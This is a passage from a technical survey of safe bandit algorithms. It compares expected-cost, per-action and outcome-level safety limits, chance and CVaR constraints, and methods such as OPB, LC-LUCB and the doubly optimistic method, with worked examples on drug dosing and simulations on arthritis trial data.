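Blending is a slower way to learn than randomizing. With a share of 0.053, the new treatment's effect on cost is only 1/19 of its full size, but the noise in the outcome is as large as before. An error in the observed average becomes 19 times larger when the learner extrapolates to the undiluted treatment. If the learner uses the earlier margin for a 1% chance of error, and the observed average equals the true mean, it needs about 6,800 rounds before it can increase the share. A learner that gave the undiluted treatment to one patient in 19 would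 have equally precise information after about 360 rounds.

Star-convexity ensures that these intermediate actions exist. The proof of the regret bound uses them the way the proof for OPB uses mixtures with the safe arm.

Star-convexity can also make the computation easy. If the set consists of finitely many segments from a_0, LC-LUCB finds the furthest permitted point on each one. The optimistic reward is convex, so its highest value on any segment is at one of the ends. LC-LUCB therefore only has to compare a_0 with these furthest points. For a general convex set, maximizing the optimistic reward can be intractable.

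The table compares how fast regret grows for the four algorithms, ignoring logarithmic factors. The benchmark is the best safe action, which for SEGE is also the best action overall.

| Algorithm | Actions and limit | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-LUCB | Convex set around zero; costs unobserved | √T with known positive slack, otherwise T^(2/3) |
| Safe-LTS | Convex set that includes zero; noisy costs observed | d^(3/2)√T |
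| SEGE | Ellipsoid; floor on reward | √T |
| LC-LUCB | Star-convex sets that may change; noisy costs observed | (1 + (1 − r_0)/(τ − c_0))d√T |

All four bounds also assume limits on the noise and on the size of the vectors. LC-LUCB's dependence on d is better than Safe-LTS's by a factor of √d, or about 3 when d = 10. In simulations with ten-dimensional actions and thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, LC-LUCB met the limit and had lower regret than Safe-LTS at every threshold.

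Even without a safety limit, no linear bandit algorithm can in general improve on √T regret by more than logarithmic factors. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) lists LC-LUCB and 2023 work by Hutchinson and colleagues as limiting every action with high probability. It also cites a method by Chaudhary and Kalathil that has regret of order T^(2/3) on a harder problem, in which the function to optimize changes over time.

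The strict guarantee depends heavily on the linear model. Suppose a drug is harmless at low doses and toxic above a certain level. A learner that has only tried low doses will fit a line to those results and may classify a toxic dose as safe. OPB avoids this error when the arms are separate, because it estimates each arm's cost only from plays of that arm.

### Playing arms until the data rule them out

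Unrelated drugs may have no safe blends to explore with, so for separate arms Chen and colleagues aim to make unsafe actions rare rather than keep every action safe.

The "doubly optimistic" method computes a lower confidence bound on each arm's mean cost and an upper confidence bound on its mean reward. Among the arms whose lower bound on cost is at most τ, it plays the one with the highest upper bound on reward. It can therefore play an arm before showing that the arm is safe, which LC-LUCB never does.

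The doubly optimistic method starts by playing every arm once, including any unsafe ones, so it does not keep every action safe. OPB meets its own, weaker limit from the first round if it treats untried arms as having the maximum cost. In exchange, the doubly optimistic method needs a safe arm to exist but doesn't need to know one in advance.

Chen and colleagues also change how they measure regret. Let r* be the mean reward of the best safe arm. Each play of arm a adds

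max(r* − r_a, c_a − τ)

to the regret, which is the lost reward or the excess cost, whichever is larger. An unsafe arm therefore can't make up for its cost with a high reward. In the earlier two-arm example, with τ = 0.1, each play of arm 2 adds 0.9 even though this arm earns twice as much as arm 1. The best policy under the expected-cost limit plays arm 2 in one round out of ten, so it adds 0.09 per round on average.

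The learner can keep playing an arm whose mean cost exceeds τ by g until the confidence margin is smaller than g. After n plays, the margin is roughly √((log T)/n), so the learner stops playing the arm after about (log T)/g² plays, or possibly sooner if its reward is low. The expected number of unsafe plays therefore grows only as log T, which doubles when T goes from a thousand rounds to a million.

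More precisely, the main term of the bound on the expected plays of an unsafe arm is ln T divided by the larger of two numbers. One measures how easily the data can show that the arm's cost is above τ, and the other how easily they can show that its reward is below r*. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

d(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where p is the arm's true mean and q is the value to rule out. The second number is zero if the arm's reward is higher than r*. Chen and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that performs well on all such problems must play each suboptimal arm a number of times that grows at least as log T. Their method is within a factor of two of this minimum.

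*Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022), with Gangrade as lead author, takes a similar approach to linear bandits with several unknown limits. It adds up lost reward and excess cost separately, counting only the positive amounts in each round, so a very safe action can't offset an unsafe one.

The softer version, which allows small violations, is hard to reconcile with the argument against alternating between a placebo and a harmful dose. Chen and colleagues defend small violations as a risk worth taking for a few patients in the hope of finding a drug that works for the population. That defense weighs harm to some patients against benefits to others, and patients who get an unsafe dose during learning are no better protected than those who get one under a mixed policy.

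A better defense is that the doubly optimistic method gives an unsafe dose only while the data leave open that the dose might be safe, whereas a mixed policy can keep giving a dose after the data have shown that it is unsafe. Someone who objects mainly to knowingly giving harmful doses has reason to prefer the doubly optimistic method, even though it offers less protection at the start.

### A simulation with arthritis data

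Chen and colleagues tested their method with response and infection rates from a phase 2 trial that compared four doses of a rheumatoid arthritis drug with a placebo (Genovese et al., 2013). They treated the response rate as the mean reward and the infection rate as the mean cost, set the threshold at 0.21, and simulated 500 runs of about 50,000 rounds each.

The table's last two columns give the regret each play adds and the main term of the bound on expected plays in 50,000 rounds. Both follow from their definitions.

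| Dose | Mean reward | Mean cost | Regret per play | Bound on plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0.109 | 446 |
| 25 mg (unsafe) | 0.340 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 317 |
| 75 mg (best safe) | 0.469 | 0.184 | 0 | None |
| 150 mg | 0.465 | 0.209 | 0.004 | Over 50,000 |
| 300 mg (unsafe) | 0.537 | 0.293 | 0.083 | 566 |

The bound allows about 880 unsafe doses in 50,000, or just under 2%. Most of these are 300 mg doses, because 300 mg has the highest response rate and the learner keeps choosing it until it has seen enough infections to rule it out. The 150 mg dose has no useful bound because its response rate is so close to that of the best safe dose, but confusing the two does little harm.

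Chen and colleagues ran the method with confidence bounds for both reward and cost, as well as two variants that choose among the permitted arms by Thompson sampling. Regret and the number of unsafe doses stayed well below the theoretical bounds for all three. The variant that used Bayesian estimates for both reward and cost did best, although its assumptions matched the way the simulation generated outcomes. (In a separate simulation, policy-based methods including OPB played unsafe arms much more often.)

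They chose the threshold of 0.21 partly to keep the gaps large enough to see results within 50,000 rounds. At a threshold of 0.2, the 150 mg dose would be unsafe by only 0.009, and they expected the learner to need 100,000 rounds just to start giving it less than about a third of the time. A count of unsafe plays would treat such a tiny excess like a large one, which is one reason they prefer their regret measure.

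Phase 2 trials usually have at most a few hundred patients. With 300 patients and a threshold of 0.21, the main term of the bound allows about 465 unsafe doses, more than the number of patients. The bound falls below the number of patients only at around 500 patients. The method may do much better in practice, but in a trial of ordinary size, the logarithmic bound does not guarantee that any patient will be spared an unsafe dose.

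## The case for limiting the outcomes that occur

A limit on every action still applies only to the action's mean cost, which averages over the noise. Suppose a drug harms 5% of the patients who take it, so that C_t is 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Its mean cost is 0.05, so it is a safe action when τ = 0.1. If 50 patients take the drug, the probability that at least one is harmed is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 0.92, even though the learner never takes an unsafe action.

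How much this matters depends on who bears the risk. If 50 patients each accept a 5% risk, each faces only the risk they agreed to. But if 50 rounds each carry a 5% risk of overloading the same power grid, and a single overload would destroy it, the grid has an 8% chance of surviving. A lower threshold would help, but keeping the chance of any harm over 50 rounds to 10% would require a harm probability of at most about 0.2% in each round.

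Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy when costs vary in severity, because a low mean can come from frequent small costs or a rare disaster. Someone who cares about the difference has to limit the costs that occur rather than their mean. The simplest rule requires C_t ≤ τ in every round, but almost no action can meet it if the noise is unbounded. If the cost only records whether a harm occurred, the rule excludes every action with any chance of harm, including a vaccine that harms one person in a million.

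### Frequency and severity

Two weaker rules tolerate some high costs. A chance constraint lets the cost exceed τ with probability at most ε. A conditional value at risk (CVaR) constraint limits the mean cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. The strict rule is an almost-sure limit if it must hold with probability 1.

The table compares four drugs and a random choice between the last of them and a harmless placebo.

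| Treatment | Cost | Mean cost | Chance that cost exceeds 0.1 | CVaR (worst 10%) | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drug | Always 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Frequent-harm drug | 0.2 with probability 0.3, otherwise 0 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rare-harm drug | 1 with probability 0.04, otherwise 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Toxic drug | 1 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
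| Toxic drug with probability 0.05, otherwise placebo | 1 with probability 0.025, otherwise 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 1 |

The first three drugs are all safe actions at τ = 0.1. A chance constraint with ε = 0.05 excludes the frequent-harm drug and allows the rare-harm drug. A CVaR limit of 0.3 does the opposite because it accounts for how bad the rare harm is, whereas a chance constraint treats costs of 0.11 and 1 the same. Only the steady drug meets an almost-sure limit of 0.1.

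Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2020), in *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits*, give the standard definition of CVaR. Let β be the worst fraction of outcomes, and let v be the lowest level that the cost stays at or below with probability at least 1 − β. Then

CVaR = v + E[max(C_t − v, 0)]/β,

where E stands for the expected value. The rare-harm drug costs nothing 96% of the time, so v = 0 for β = 0.1, and its CVaR is 0.04/0.1 = 0.4. If β is 1, the CVaR is simply the mean. As β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the highest possible cost, a link to worst-case reasoning that *Exploration vs Exploitation vs Safety* (2014) points out for rewards.

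The last row of the table shows that a mixture with the toxic drug can satisfy both a CVaR limit and a chance constraint before the draw. After the draw, patients who get that drug face a 50% chance of harm, so the policy fails both limits. An almost-sure limit gives the same result before and after the draw, because a mixture is certain to stay at or below τ only if every action in it is.

If costs are binary (harm or no harm), a chance constraint applied after the action is drawn is equivalent to an action-level limit with τ replaced by ε. The case for a separate limit on outcomes is therefore strongest when the severity of harm varies or when no chance of harm is acceptable.

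### Choosing a dose with noisy effects

Most safe bandit methods limit only mean costs, as Dragazis and Pacchiano note. For example, *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) requires the limit to hold with high probability in every round, but the limit applies to a policy's expected costs.

Dragazis and Pacchiano instead apply a chance constraint to the chosen dose. Each dose has a known strength g between 0 and 1, which multiplies both the patient's mean cost and the noise. A zero dose has no cost and no noise, so the learner always has something safe to do. If m is the patient's mean cost at full strength, the learner may give a dose that satisfies

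g × (m + κ√(2 ln(1/ε))) ≤ τ.

The noise must be sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that extreme values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation κ. The learner must know κ or an upper bound on it.

Suppose m = 0.3, κ = 0.1 and τ = 0.1. A limit on the mean cost alone allows a strength of 0.33, while the chance constraint with ε = 0.05 allows 0.18. The chance constraint still leaves a 5% chance of an excessive cost in each round, and that risk adds up over rounds, as in the example of the 50 patients. For a 95% chance of no excessive cost in 10,000 rounds, the learner can set ε to 0.05/10,000. Under the assumption about the noise, this lowers the permitted strength to 0.13, about a third less than 0.18.

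The learner doesn't know m, so it uses a pessimistic estimate from a linear model of the patient's characteristics. It gives the strongest permitted dose if its optimistic estimate of the reward is positive, and no dose otherwise. Its regret relative to the best dose that satisfies the same inequality grows as d√T, up to logarithmic factors. This regret doesn't count all the reward lost to the safety limit. In the example, a strength of 0.22 would meet the 5% limit if the noise were known to be normal, but the inequality limits the benchmark to 0.18 as well.

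Learning is easy in this model because the noise shrinks in proportion to the dose. Dividing the observed cost by g gives m plus noise that is the same size at every dose, so a weak dose is as informative as a strong one. A blend of treatments is far less informative when its noise stays the same size, as in the LC-LUCB example. Measurement error usually doesn't shrink with the dose, so weak doses may be less informative in practice than in this model.

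In experiments with thresholds from 0.1 to 1, the method exceeded the threshold in 0.02% of rounds, while a baseline that limited only the expected cost exceeded it in 13% to 24%. Dragazis and Pacchiano acknowledge that the baseline was not meant to control realized costs, so the comparison mainly shows how different the two limits are. They also tested the method on battery data, with electric current as the dose and temperature as the cost. They fitted a linear model to half of the data and treated it as the truth, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when costs aren't linear.

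### Limiting each arm's worst outcomes

Kagrecha and colleagues put a CVaR limit on each arm separately, so the limit applies to whichever arm is drawn. In their model, every play causes a loss, and the learner looks for the arm with the lowest mean loss among those whose CVaR is at most τ. The learner plays every arm once and then, like the doubly optimistic method of Chen and colleagues, keeps each arm available until it can conclude from the data that the arm is too risky.

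For an arm with a lower mean loss than the best permitted arm but a CVaR that exceeds τ by g, the bound on expected plays grows as

(log T)/(β²g²).

Tails are hard to estimate because most outcomes provide little information about them. In this bound, limiting the worst 5% of outcomes instead of the mean multiplies the number of plays by 400. Kagrecha and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that performs well on all problems of this kind must play the wrong arms at least on the order of log T times. The guarantee requires a known bound on the spread of the losses or a similar condition. If no arm meets the limit, the algorithm settles on the least risky one and usually reports that the limit can't be met.

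*Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for Gaussian CVaR Bandits* (Chang, Zhu and Tan, 2020) replaces the confidence bounds with Thompson sampling, but its formula for the CVaR of a normal distribution gives the mean the wrong weight.

*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) instead limits the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of all the losses in a run. One large loss can change which other rounds count among the worst, so the CVaR is not an average of separate per-round values. Like a cumulative budget, this limit does not protect each round individually.

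### Dropping arms that do harm

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies arms that either do harm or don't in each round. In the strict version of the problem, an arm is unsafe if it has any chance of doing harm. The learner starts without a known safe arm. It draws from the remaining arms and drops an arm the first time that arm does harm. It therefore never drops a safe arm and suffers at most one harm from each unsafe arm.

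Exposure is the number of times the learner plays an unsafe arm, whether or not harm follows. If the learner drops an arm after its first harm, an arm with harm probability c_a lasts 1/c_a plays on average, so the expected exposure is at most the sum of 1/c_a over the unsafe arms. An arm that harms half of its patients lasts two plays on average and one that harms one in a thousand lasts a thousand, although each does harm only once.

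The learner finds all the unsafe arms in a finite expected number of rounds. If five of ten arms are unsafe, each with a harm probability of at least 0.05, and the learner chooses evenly among the remaining arms, the expected number is at most about 330. Castellano and colleagues' simplified formula gives 280, but the last step of its derivation replaces a sum with a logarithm that is too small. The bound does not cover reward, which the bandit algorithm does not use.

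If the limit allows a harm probability of up to τ, a single harm no longer proves that an arm is unsafe. Castellano and colleagues therefore give each arm a score that measures how much better its record fits a harm probability of τ than a lower one of τ − s. Each harm raises the score and each harmless play lowers it. The learner drops the arm when the score reaches ln(1/η), where η is the accepted chance of dropping an arm whose harm probability is at most τ − s.

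With τ = 0.1, s = 0.05 and η = 0.05, each harm adds 0.69 to the score, each harmless play subtracts 0.05, and the learner drops the arm at a score of 3. It therefore takes at least five harms to drop an arm. For an arm only just over the limit, the expected number of plays is at most

(ln(1/η) + ln(τ/(τ − s)))/d(τ‖τ − s),

or about 179, with about 18 harms. (Castellano and colleagues give a lower figure of 146, but they overlook how far the last harm can carry the score past 3.) If s is 0.01, the bound rises to about 5,200 plays.

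A larger s makes the test faster, but the test may drop a safe arm whose harm probability is between τ − s and τ. The doubly optimistic method faces the same statistical problem and plays unsafe arms more often as T grows. Castellano and colleagues can bound exposure because they accept a fixed risk of losing good arms.

### What finite data cannot rule out

An arm that harms one patient in a thousand has a 74% chance of harming no one in 300 plays. So no finite record of harmless plays can show that an arm never does harm. The result about finding every unsafe arm in finite time doesn't change this, because the learner can't tell when it has found the last one.

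Chance constraints have a milder version of the problem. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) bounds how far the true probability of an excessive cost may exceed its estimate. In an example with a 20% tolerance, the data guarantee only that the true probability is at most about 30%. The CVaR guarantee in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) likewise holds only up to a margin of error, and only after enough visits to each branch of the search.

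One reply is to rely on prior knowledge. If the learner knows that every unsafe arm does harm at least 5% of the time, 59 harmless plays are enough to declare an arm safe with less than a 5% chance of error. Dragazis and Pacchiano rely on knowledge about the noise instead. Such knowledge can be wrong. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) tests methods that search for a system's best setting while keeping it safe. When the noise had heavier tails than the standard methods assume and grew with the chosen action, those methods explored too aggressively and risked breaking the safety limit. The paper's own method avoids this by simulating the noise, which requires a suitable noise model.

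Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, ask how a learner could identify catastrophic actions without trying them. They argue that methods with a known safe action generally rely on a limit to how bad one round can be. OPB can try an unknown arm in one round out of 19 only because costs can't exceed 1. If costs have no limit, even a small chance of playing the arm can make the expected cost infinite.

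In Liaw and Plaut's model, the learner sees a situation and either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining is always safe. The learner knows that the policy works in familiar situations and that its reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar, so it can explore near what it knows and abstain elsewhere. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee an average loss per round that shrinks to zero if every situation is far from familiar. Other researchers let the learner ask a human for help, but a human may not always be available.

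Another reply is to accept some harm and set a budget for it. A learner that drops each arm at its first harm causes at most one harm per arm, so a budget of ten harms is enough for ten arms. With a smaller budget, it needs an arm known to be harmless to switch to once the budget is used up. Castellano and colleagues extend their multi-step method to budgets of this kind, which must hold with probability 1. A budget suits harms that a trial or a company can survive and learn from, although the earliest patients may bear most of them. It does not help if a single overload would destroy the power grid.

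## How many unsafe actions each guarantee permits

A learner that always meets the outcome-level limit also meets the other two, but the reverse is false. The expected-cost limit permits many unsafe actions.

### Which limits imply which

Suppose the outcome-level limit holds, so that C_t ≤ τ with probability 1. If an action a that the policy might draw sometimes had a cost above τ, the policy would sometimes break this limit. All the costs that a produces are therefore at most τ, and so is their average, c_a, which means the action-level limit also holds.

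Now suppose that c_a ≤ τ for every action the policy might draw. Unsafe arms then have probability zero, and

π_t(1)c_1 + … + π_t(K)c_K ≤ π_t(1)τ + … + π_t(K)τ = τ,

because the probabilities add up to 1. This is the expected-cost limit.

Neither implication holds in reverse, as the earlier examples at τ = 0.1 show. Arm 3, which costs 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, meets the action-level limit but not the outcome-level limit. The policy that plays arm 2 with probability 0.1 and arm 1 otherwise meets the expected-cost limit but not the action-level limit.

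Wachi and colleagues call one constraint a conservative approximation of another if every policy that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The action-level limit is a conservative approximation of the expected-cost limit, so an algorithm that satisfies the action-level limit can also be used when only the expected-cost limit is required. An algorithm built for the expected-cost limit, however, can badly violate the action-level limit.

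A chance constraint, which requires that an action's cost exceed τ with probability at most ε, can permit unsafe actions, meaning those whose mean cost exceeds τ. For example, with τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, an action that costs 1 with probability 0.05 and 0.1 otherwise satisfies the constraint, but its mean cost is 0.145. If costs can't exceed 1, the mean cost of a permitted action is at most τ + ε(1 − τ), so it can exceed τ only slightly when ε is small.

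Limiting the cost of actions also limits a policy's expected cost only if the limit applies to every action the policy might draw, not just the one it draws. Suppose a learner plays the arm of mean cost 1 with probability 0.5 and the harmless arm otherwise. If it draws the harmless arm, its action is safe, but its policy still has an expected cost of 0.5.

A learner that has to estimate the costs can guarantee the action-level limit only with probability 1 − δ over a run of T rounds. In the remaining cases it could take an unsafe action in every round, so the expected number of unsafe actions can be as high as δT. With δ = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, that is 100. Lowering δ to 0.0001 reduces this bound to 1 and multiplies the margin √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) by only about 1.4.

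### How much weight an unsafe arm can get

When a policy mixes an unsafe arm of mean cost c_u with a safe arm of mean cost c_0, the earlier formula for trying a new arm gives the largest permitted weight on the unsafe arm, with c_u in place of the pessimistic estimate V:

w = (τ − c_0)/(c_u − c_0).

With τ = 0.5, c_0 = 0 and c_u = 0.6, the weight on the unsafe action is 0.5/0.6 = 5/6. The policy meets the expected-cost limit in every round, but on average five of every six actions it takes are unsafe.

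In the table, τ = 0.5, c_0 = 0, and the unsafe arm's cost c_u varies. The last column gives w(c_u − τ), the amount by which the cost of unsafe actions exceeds the threshold, averaged over all rounds.

| Mean cost of the unsafe arm | Largest weight | Unsafe plays in 10,000 rounds | Excess cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.98 | 9,804 | 0.010 |
| 0.60 | 0.83 | 8,333 | 0.083 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 6,667 | 0.167 |
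| 1.00 | 0.50 | 5,000 | 0.250 |

The number of unsafe plays is largest when the arm is barely unsafe, and the excess cost is largest when the arm's cost is as high as possible. The number of unsafe plays is the right measure if τ marks a real boundary, such as the risk an ethics committee has approved for each patient. If τ is a rough judgment, the excess cost is more informative.

With more than two arms, the cheapest arm sets the bound, because it offsets the most cost. Let its mean cost be c_min. The total weight on arms that exceed τ by at least g is then at most

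(τ − c_min)/(τ + g − c_min).

As g shrinks towards zero, this approaches 1 but never reaches it, because a policy that drew only unsafe arms would have an expected cost above τ.

OPB's regret proof mixes the optimal policy with the safe arm. In the 2020 version, Pacchiano and colleagues describe the optimal policy's share of the mixture as a measure of its safety. That share shows how close the learner is to confirming that the policy meets the expected-cost limit, so it can rise to 1 even if the policy plays an unsafe arm five times in six.

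### What the limit does rule out

The expected-cost limit is more useful against actions that are far over the threshold. By Markov's inequality, if a quantity is never negative and has a mean of at most τ, the probability that it is kτ or more is at most 1/k.

The mean cost of the drawn action averages out to the policy's expected cost, so by Markov's inequality the probability that it is at least kτ is at most 1/k. For k = 1 this bound is 1, so the limit on the average alone puts little or no restriction on how often the learner takes actions that cost τ or slightly more. The bound falls to one in five for k = 5 and one in ten for k = 10. In the two-arm example with τ = 0.1, arm 2 costs ten times the threshold and the best policy plays it with probability exactly 0.1, so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions.

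A smaller τ gives more protection. Mean costs can't exceed 1, so with τ = 0.5 the largest useful k is 2, and a policy may choose the worst possible action up to half the time. With τ = 0.01, it may choose such an action at most once in a hundred rounds on average.

Markov's inequality also bounds the realized cost. Before the learner draws its action, the probability that the realized cost is kτ or more is at most 1/k under either limit on mean costs. The arm that costs 1 with probability 0.1 reaches this bound, as does the mixture that plays arm 2 with probability 0.1. After the draw, the bound still holds under the action-level limit but may fail under the expected-cost limit.

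### Why unsafe plays keep accumulating

Learning does not end unsafe plays if the best policy includes an unsafe arm. Over 10,000 rounds of the two-arm example, the best policy makes about 1,000 unsafe plays, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30. Its chance of making no unsafe play in the first 50 rounds is about 0.5%.

We can work out how many unsafe plays low regret requires. Let p_t be the probability that a learner gives arm 2 in round t. Its expected reward in that round is 0.5 + 0.5p_t, compared with 0.55 for the best policy, so its regret in the round is 0.05 − 0.5p_t. Adding this up over T rounds and rearranging gives

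expected unsafe plays = 0.1T − 2 × expected regret.

A learner with regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds therefore makes 800 unsafe plays on average, and one with regret of 20 makes 960. Only a learner with regret of 500 avoids arm 2 altogether. If regret grows as √T, the share of unsafe plays approaches one in ten. Chen and colleagues use this example to argue that any algorithm with low regret against the best policy must play arm 2 in a fixed fraction of rounds.

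The average cost gives no hint of this. In the example it equals the share of unsafe plays, so over 10,000 rounds it is 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.003. Over a million rounds, the standard deviation falls to 0.0003, while the number of unsafe plays rises to 100,000. The average also stays under control for any other learner that meets the expected-cost limit in every round. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard result about sums of bounded random quantities, its total cost over T rounds is at most

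τT + √((T/2) ln(1/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For τ = 0.1, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this is about 1,152, or 0.115 per round. Someone who monitors only the average cost will see it settle at or below the threshold, and a longer run will look more reassuring.

Pacchiano and colleagues report OPB's cost in their experiments but not how often it played an unsafe arm, although two of the arms in their four-arm experiment were unsafe at a threshold of 0.2.

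The next table compares the rules on the two-arm example over 10,000 rounds, assuming that the confidence bounds hold.

| Rule | Unsafe plays of arm 2 |
|---|---|
| Outcome-level limit, always satisfied | 0 |
| Action-level limit | 0 |
| Doubly optimistic method | At most 7 |
| Expected-cost limit, best policy | About 1,000 |
| Total budget of 1,000, best plan | 1,000 |

The figure for the doubly optimistic method follows from the confidence bounds in Chen and colleagues' theorem. Arm 2 costs 1 every time, so the lower bound on its cost after n plays is e^(−γ/n), where γ = ln(T(ln T)³), or about 15.9. This lower bound first exceeds 0.1 after seven plays.

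### A simulation with four arms

Chen and colleagues tested whether methods designed for policies play unsafe arms too often in practice. They compared two such methods with their own, which is optimistic about both rewards and costs. The first was OPB, which they call Pess. The second, by Agrawal and Devanur (2014), is also optimistic about both, but it chooses a policy and aims to keep the total cost of the run within a budget. The comparison used two problems, each with a threshold of 0.5. Rewards and costs were always 0 or 1 and independent of each other. Each method ran 100 times for 50,000 rounds.

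| Arm | Mean cost | Mean reward, case 1 | Mean reward, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (known safe arm) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 (unsafe) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In case 1, the average number of unsafe plays grew linearly for both policy-based methods. Chen and colleagues explain that two policies are optimal, one that plays only arm 3 and one that plays arms 2 and 4 equally often, and that the methods settle on one of them essentially at random.

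Infinitely many policies are optimal. Every arm's mean reward equals its mean cost, so a policy's expected reward equals its expected cost, and any mixture with an expected cost of 0.5 is optimal. The mixture from the weight formula, for example, plays arm 4 with probability 5/6 and arm 1 otherwise. Over 50,000 rounds, an optimal policy may therefore make between zero and about 41,700 unsafe plays. All of these policies have zero regret against the best policy under the expected-cost limit. Under the measure Chen and colleagues prefer, which counts lost reward or excess cost, the mixture of arms 2 and 4 adds 0.1 per round, or 5,000 over the run.

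Case 1 is artificial, since real rewards and costs would rarely match exactly. It is also the easiest case to fix. With the true means, the learner could break ties in favor of safe arms and avoid every unsafe play without losing any reward. But it has only noisy estimates, which almost never tie, and a small error can make the mixture with arm 4 look better than arm 3.

Case 2 removes the tie by raising the mean reward of arm 3 to 0.6, so the best policy now plays only arm 3, which is safe. The policy-based methods still made at least 8,000 unsafe plays (16% of rounds), while the doubly optimistic method made about 550 (1.1%). Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration, since a method that chooses among all possible mixtures has many more options to tell apart than one that chooses among four arms.

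Unsafe plays in case 2 lower the reward, so they have a different cause from those in the two-arm example. A policy that gives arm 4 a weight of w has to offset an excess cost of 0.1w with lower-cost arms. Moving weight from arm 3 to arm 1 gives up 0.6 of reward to save 0.5 of cost, while moving it to arm 2 gives up 0.2 to save 0.1. Arm 1 loses less reward per unit of cost saved, 1.2 compared with 2, so the policy loses at least 0.12w of reward per round. OPB's regret is therefore at least 0.12 times its expected number of unsafe plays. Since its regret grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors, neither does that number, and unsafe plays must eventually become rare.

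The published theorem doesn't show when that happens. With four arms, δ = 0.01 and 50,000 rounds, OPB's regret bound is about 71,000, more than twice the total reward of the best policy. The doubly optimistic method's log T bound is a much stronger guarantee about unsafe plays.

The researchers who proposed the doubly optimistic method ran this comparison, and it measures what their method was designed to control. They gave all three methods the same type of confidence bound, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and mention no enlarged reward bonus for OPB. The simulation therefore tests OPB's way of choosing policies but may not reproduce the algorithm that Pacchiano and colleagues analyzed. In both cases, arm 3's mean cost is exactly at the limit of 0.5, so OPB can never play it alone while its pessimistic cost is above its true cost. This makes the problem harder for a pessimistic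 method than one in which the best arm's mean cost is below the limit.

Counting the rounds that break the expected-cost limit would reverse the ranking. The doubly optimistic method puts all its probability on one arm, except when it chooses randomly among tied arms, so each of its roughly 550 unsafe plays is also a round with an expected cost of 0.6. With high probability, OPB never breaks that limit. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (2023), which proposes a different approach, notes a weakness in each of these. The expected-cost approach requires the constraint to hold only in expectation over the chosen distribution, and the doubly optimistic approach aims for violations that grow more slowly than T without ensuring safety in each round. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) proves that violations grow at most as log² T, up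 to a fixed precision.

The ranking of the two policy-based methods also depends on the measure. In case 2, the budget-based method made more unsafe plays than OPB but had lower regret as Chen and colleagues define it. Playing arm 4 adds 0.1 to that regret, less than the 0.2 added by playing the safe arm 2.

The number of unsafe actions is also sensitive to the safety threshold. In their simulation with arthritis data, Chen and colleagues also tried lowering the threshold on the infection rate from 0.21 to 0.19. This made the 150 mg dose unsafe, because its infection rate of 0.209 exceeds the lower threshold by 0.019. The main term of the bound on unsafe doses in 50,000 rounds rises from about 880 to more than 10,000, almost entirely because of this dose. The number of unsafe doses in the simulation also rose, while regret increased only slightly.

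### Lowering the threshold

Under an expected-cost limit, giving the learner a threshold τ′ below the real one reduces the largest weight it can put on an unsafe arm to (τ′ − c_0)/(c_u − c_0). With c_0 = 0 and c_u = 0.6, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 halves this weight from 0.83 to 0.42, and lowering it to 0.1 reduces the weight to 0.17. The weight reaches zero only when τ′ equals c_0, and the learner can then no longer explore.

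The learner doesn't know how costly the unsafe arms are, so it has to allow for one just above τ. To keep the probability of playing such an arm at or below ε, it needs

τ′ ≤ c_0 + ε(τ − c_0).

The safety gap must therefore shrink to a fraction ε of its original size. With τ = 0.5, c_0 = 0 and ε = 0.05, the new threshold is 0.025. This lower threshold restricts safe arms almost as severely as unsafe ones. An arm with a mean cost of 0.4, which the learner could play in every round under the original threshold, now gets a weight of at most 0.025/0.4, or about 6%.

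Lowering the threshold corrects for estimation error better than it prevents unsafe actions. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train robots by trial and error under a limit on a quantity that the learner can only estimate. They prove that, with high probability, a policy that starts out safe exceeds the limit by no more than a margin that depends on the bias and sampling error of the estimates. Tightening the limit by this margin is therefore enough to satisfy the original limit. This works because the error and the limit concern the same quantity. An expected-cost limit permits unsafe actions because it constrains only the average cost, so they can occur even when the average is estimated exactly.

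### Limiting the probability of an unsafe action

Another possible repair changes the cost itself. Let u_a be 1 if c_a > τ and 0 otherwise, and require

π_t(1)u_1 + … + π_t(K)u_K ≤ ε.

The left side is the probability that the learner draws an unsafe action, so an expected-cost limit on this indicator is a limit on that probability. Over T rounds, it permits at most εT unsafe actions in expectation. With ε = 0.01, that is at most 100 in 10,000 rounds, whatever the arms' costs are.

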